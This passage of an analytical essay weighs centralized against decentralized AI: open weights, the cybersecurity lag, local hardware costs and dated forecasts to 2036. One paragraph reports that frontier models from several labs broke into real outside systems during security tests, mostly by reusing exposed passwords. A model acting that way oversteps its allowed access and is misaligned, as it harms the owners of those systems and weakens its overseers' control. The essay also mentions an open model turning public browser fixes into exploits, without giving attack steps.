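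Real models are less independent than this. They learn from much of the same text, and some developers train on other models' answers, which can spread one model's blind spots to others. Customers also may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, a company that bought access to both models for variety might have received Claude's answers from both.

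That case also shows how much a provider can learn about people. The forwarded requests included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic's investigators could examine material from people who had never chosen to be its customers. They were looking for misuse, but an authoritarian government could make a provider search the same kind of records for dissidents. As people bring more of their medical, legal and personal problems to AI, such records will reveal more about them.

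Finally, the companies that would guard the most dangerous models have had trouble containing their own models. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Screening customers would not have prevented these incidents, because no customer was involved. Concentration leaves the strongest models, including unreleased ones, with a few organizations, and a careless test at any of them can affect everyone else.

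Open weights would address only some of these objections. They would help a hospital that an American order had cut off, and they would make it harder for any company to control what people read. They would do little about careless testing, because a lab can make that mistake whether or not it publishes its models. They also don't always protect people from surveillance. Mali's system is difficult to stop because it doesn't depend on a foreign provider.

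### What a few months are worth

Defenders of restricted release can argue that even a lead of several months gives people time to fix software before attackers have similar tools. Interconnects, which opposes a general ban on open models, also welcomes a delay between closed and open models, calling it "a good balance". Its rough guess is that running an open model as large as Mythos might take about a hundred H100 chips and cost $10,000 a day, which would put it out of many people's reach.

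Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months. Counting from April, that would give the first Mythos partners until October or November. They might get longer, because Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Fixing 10,000 flaws in six months would mean fixing about 55 a day. That is a lot, but the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

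A security fix protects people only once it is installed on their machines, and publishing it can reveal the flaw to attackers before then. Epoch AI reported in October that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. An attacker with an open model may therefore not need to match Mythos at finding unknown flaws. Faster patching by developers helps much less if updates take weeks to reach users, and some organizations take far longer than that to install them.

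Critics of restriction think attackers will get what they need anyway. An article in Lawfare points to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which did nearly as well as leading closed models on some cybersecurity tasks within about two months of their release. However, the evaluation it cites found K2.5 weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws, the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier expects company safeguards to fail eventually because people will be able to run capable models on their own computers. This seems likely for any ability that small models can learn, but delaying attackers would still have some value.

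Wider access can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Zhipu, to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted there, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

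Defenders don't always need a model's weights, though. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of tests in nine public bodies, reports that a month of searching for weaknesses with frontier models cost £13,000 in tokens. The organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses they found. At that price, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to giving more hospitals and small countries access to hosted models. The harder problems are deciding whom to trust with access and finding people to fix the weaknesses.

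For other dangers, a lag may help much less. A software company can quickly send a fix to a billion devices, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new virus could easily take longer than open models need to catch up. The argument for publishing weights after a short delay is therefore much stronger for a model that is good at finding software flaws than for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

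## What the cases share and what they imply for the next decade

Eight forces help explain the two past shifts in computing and the five present ways of running or training AI models. In the table, "in" means a force favors a few large operators, and "out" means it favors many smaller owners. Multi-site training counts as "in" even when the machines are spread across several states, because one company controls them all. The last column rates the evidence for the whole row.

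| Force | Mainframes to PCs | PCs to cloud | Hosted frontier models | Models on laptops | Independent hosts | Multi-site training | Internet training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | In, then out | In | In | In | In, up to a medium-sized cluster | In | In | Strong |
| Smallest machine that does the job | Out | Little effect | In | Out for easy tasks | Out, but not to homes | In | In | Strong for today, weak for 2036 |
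| Price trend for small hardware | Out | Little effect | Little effect | Out until 2025, in since | Little effect | Little effect | Out, weakly | Moderate |
| Communication cost | Out | In | In | Out for robots | Little effect | In | In | Strong |
| Pooled demand | In | In | In | In | In, weakly | Little effect | Out, weakly | Strong for running models, weak for training |
| Privacy and control | Out | Mixed | Out | Out | Out | In | Out | Moderate |
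| Capital | Out | In | In | Out, if the owner needs a laptop anyway | Out | In | In | Strong |
| Government action | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed | Little effect | Mixed | Mixed | Little effect so far | Weak |

Two forces, network speed and the cost of buying computers, favored decentralization in the earlier cases and centralization in the later one. Slow telephone lines helped the personal computer, and broadband later helped the cloud. A department could buy a minicomputer from its own budget, but a start-up in the 2000s rented thousands of servers that it could never have bought.

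The wish for privacy and control favors decentralization in five of the seven columns, but it led departments to leave the mainframe only once they could afford to. Privacy will probably move AI work to local models mainly where those models are already good enough and cheap enough.

The evidence on government action is the weakest because the rules are new and can change within weeks, as they did when the US government suspended access to Anthropic's strongest models. The long-run effect of government action also depends on the AI ability it targets. Fogelson and colleagues argue that export controls can preserve a lead in abilities with no performance ceiling, but that in abilities with a ceiling they only delay a rival whose chips and algorithms keep improving.

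### Where the personal computer analogy holds

Personal computers succeeded without outperforming mainframes, and local models can succeed without outperforming the best hosted ones. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder describes asking Claude Fable 5 everyday questions about cooking and cars and noticing no great improvement over earlier models. Fable 5 was far better at difficult software engineering, but most people's daily questions don't require that ability.

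Small machines also quickly gain abilities that only frontier models once had. In *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, Tunguz (2026) expects AI to follow the path from mainframes to personal computers. An earlier post by Tunguz noted that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, had matched GPT-4o on HumanEval 23 months after GPT-4o's release, with about 1/450 as many weights. HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises, so this result is weak evidence about long or unusual tasks.

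### Where it breaks

Small computers such as the PDP-8 were also expensive per unit of work at first, but microprocessors later made them the cheaper way to do many calculations.

Small-scale AI is now at the expensive stage. Tokens from a small server cost roughly thirty to eighty times as much as tokens from a large cluster running the same model. But this gap comes mainly from batching, so the ratio stays about the same if both switch to a better chip.

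The ratio may still stop mattering for cheap tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall in AI's price at thirteenfold. At five- to tenfold, a thirtyfold gap equals one and a half to two years of price cuts. If home costs fall as fast, someone running a model at home pays what a data center's customers paid about two years earlier. Both amounts are tiny for drafting a letter, but the difference could be most of the bill for an agent that works all day.

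The price of the machine is a larger obstacle. Ackerman (2026) reports in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* that the best versions of computers designed for local AI have 128 GB of memory, while hosted subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month. Pateder puts the price of a high-memory machine at about $5,000. Excluding electricity, that would pay for 25 months of the most expensive subscription or almost 21 years of the cheapest. Only heavy users could justify buying the machine to save money, and they are the most likely to want the strongest model. A small model avoids this problem if it runs on a laptop the user already owns.

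Hardware is also improving more slowly than it did in the personal computer's early decades. Tunguz reports that the energy efficiency of graphics chips now doubles about every 2.7 years, compared with every 1.5 years then. Over ten years, that is a 13-fold improvement instead of a hundredfold one. Most of the recent gain in local AI's efficiency came from better models, which data centers can run too. Tunguz's headline figure of 89% for local models is the combined score from *Intelligence per Watt*, which no single model reached.

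The most important difference may be that users' needs can grow as frontier models improve. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each interval, so larger models eventually add little. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and keeps benefiting from larger models.

Early buyers of personal computers often had no access to a mainframe, so they compared the new machine with paper and a calculator. AI users can open a hosted model on the same laptop that runs the local one, so they can see every improvement at the frontier and would have to ignore it to stay with the local model.

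### Forecasts with dates

Pateder expects a model at Fable 5's level to fit in 16 GB of memory by early 2029. Pateder bases this estimate on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months and that laptops do not improve. Pateder expects matching performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months, until sometime between mid-2029 and early 2030.

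Pateder's date is plausible. Kimi K3.1 Pro should be at least as capable as Fable 5 on such benchmarks if it trails the December frontier by only three months. Its 1.4 TB of weights would have to shrink 88-fold to fit in 16 GB. At the ninefold yearly improvement that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* infers from prices, this would take two years, until late 2028. But *The Price of Progress* attributes only about a threefold yearly gain to algorithms, and at that rate it would take four years, until the end of 2030. Pateder's date is closer to the earlier estimate. On either estimate, a model this capable would fit in 32 GB four to eight months sooner.

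Even if Pateder is right, the laptop will be far behind the best models. Epoch AI finds that those models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. If that continues, the frontier will be about 37 points above Fable 5 by early 2029. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5, which came out eleven months apart, differ by 13 points.

The blogger solresol forecast in July 2026 that a model in Mythos's class would run on a consumer graphics card in 2028 or 2029, and that ordinary office workers would have an equivalent of Fable 5 on their own machines in late 2029. To get there, solresol added three lags: four to eight months from the frontier to open weights, 10 to 20 more to a gaming computer, and another 12 to an office desktop. Counting from Fable 5's release, the total puts the model on office desktops between August 2028 and October 2029, so the forecast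 of late 2029 uses the slow end of the range.

Some of these lags are guesses, and solresol admits to a terrible forecasting record, though mostly from expecting too little progress. Solresol also gives no test for whether the forecast came true. Pateder's forecast is easier to check because anyone can compare benchmark scores. Solresol points out that most companies would rather keep AI on central machines, where they can supervise and report on its use. Office desktops could therefore remain mostly terminals even if they can run capable AI locally.

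In arguing for hosted models, Goedecke makes the same prediction about where heavy work will happen, but sets no date by which local models must have failed. The argument is more useful as a list of developments to watch.

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends current trends to training runs that use 1,000 times the computation of the largest models of 2025 and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that is about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that chip factories could supply enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The central estimate requires 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run.

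A rough calculation shows how much the largest training runs depend on spending. Chip makers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. That implies sales of about 33 million in 2026. If spending then stayed flat while computing power per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, cumulative sales would reach about 380 million by the end of 2030. The run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need more than a quarter of those chips, and the thousandfold run about a seventh. One very rich company could conceivably do the thousandfold run, but several could hardly do it at once without much more investment.

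Revenue has to pay for this. *AI in 2030* assumes that the labs' revenue keeps tripling each year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. But Fortune reported in December that the rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Another Epoch AI article judged in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but AI shares have fallen since.

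Training time and electricity also limit the projected growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by around 2029 (range 2026 to 2036). Epoch doubts that developers will accept runs much longer than that. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A campus like the one SpaceX plans could supply the low end, but the high end would probably take several sites.

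The number of large models can grow even as the largest models get larger. Epoch AI projects ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The total could be very different, because it depends on how much companies invest and how many of them train models near the largest size. But if the projection is even roughly right, California's threshold will cover far more than the frontier models.

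### Who gains from each answer

Many of the forecasters have a commercial interest in the subject. Tunguz invests in start-ups, as Levine did when he predicted the end of the cloud. iTech Post's *Perplexity's AI Vision Could Turn Your Laptop Into a Personal Data Center* (2026) reports a similar prediction from Aravind Srinivas, whose company, Perplexity, would spend less on computing if customers' laptops did more of the work. Anthropic sells hosted models, and limits on Chinese developers' access to chips would hold back some of its cheapest competitors.

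*AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) finds that hardware makers and AI companies are converging on a mix of on-device and cloud computing. This suits both groups, since customers would buy a new computer and keep their subscriptions. Nvidia does well either way because it sells chips for both laptops and data centers. The forecasts may be right despite these interests, but a dated, testable prediction deserves more weight than a company's general vision.

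### Four forecasts to 2036

If more computation keeps producing abilities that people will pay for, frontier training will very probably remain with a handful of companies, perhaps joined by one or two governments. The biggest data centers are growing faster than the chip market. According to *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while worldwide chip sales double every nine.

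More efficient training alone would not overturn the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, a training run over the internet as large as Covenant-72B's could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 by the middle of 2029, or by late 2031 if the factor is only three. But frontier models would be more capable by then, and the networks that train over the internet probably won't match the scale of frontier training this decade.

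A long plateau, in which much larger training runs brought almost no useful improvement, would overturn this conclusion. The think tank CFG describes such a future, with investment stalling and smaller local models taking over by 2027. CFG's scenario has models still failing at basic reasoning in 2026, which has not come true, but a plateau could come later.

**Frontier inference** will probably stay in data centers too, though not always the developer's own. This forecast depends on the best models remaining too large for personal machines and on people continuing to give them long jobs. It doesn't depend on a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the chips under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them. If there isn't enough, hosted models will get cheaper, which will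 make buying a large machine for the home even harder to justify.

This could change if an inexpensive chip could serve one user at about the per-user cost of a cluster serving thousands, or if models stopped growing. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 1.9 years, the memory of a top laptop would grow from 128 GB to the 1.4 TB that K3 needs by about 2033, or 2035 if the present shortage holds back growth until late 2028. An owner could then run a model of K3's size at home within the next decade, but it would be a frontier model only if frontier models had stopped getting larger.

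**Everyday inference** is the most likely to move from data centers to personal devices. By 2036, those devices will probably handle most short requests, such as summarizing a message or drafting a reply, while data centers still do most of the computation. Suppose someone makes 20 short requests a day on a phone, each with a 500-token answer, and also gives a hosted agent one job a day that takes a million tokens. The phone handles about 95% of the requests but generates only about 1% of the tokens.

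This forecast assumes that memory becomes affordable again and that phone and computer makers send easy requests to the local model by default. Most people will never choose where a request goes, so operating system makers will greatly influence the result. The forecast fails if free hosted services become so good and so private that those companies see no reason to set aside memory for a local model. It also fails if people come to expect even a short request to start a long search through their mail, their files and the web.

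**Hosting of open models** will probably remain spread among many companies, with the best open weights several months to a year behind the closed frontier. This is the least certain of the four forecasts. A medium-sized cluster gets most of the savings from batching, which favors having many hosts, but the forecast assumes that at least one well-funded developer keeps publishing very large models, and the developers doing so today are mostly Chinese companies.

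China's government could stop allowing open release. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Xi Jinping's July 2026 commitment to open source will last and considers three futures: continued open release, restricted access like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and nationalization. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* treats all three as plausible and describes one in which outsiders hear only rumors of the strongest Chinese model. The commitment will be tested when a Chinese developer has a model that Beijing considers dangerous to publish.

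American policy could also lengthen the lag. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs are short of computing power and have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by training on the outputs of American models. If so, closing both routes would hurt open-weight models more than another year of ordinary competition. Hosts could keep using their existing weights for routine work, but customers with harder work would probably move to closed models.
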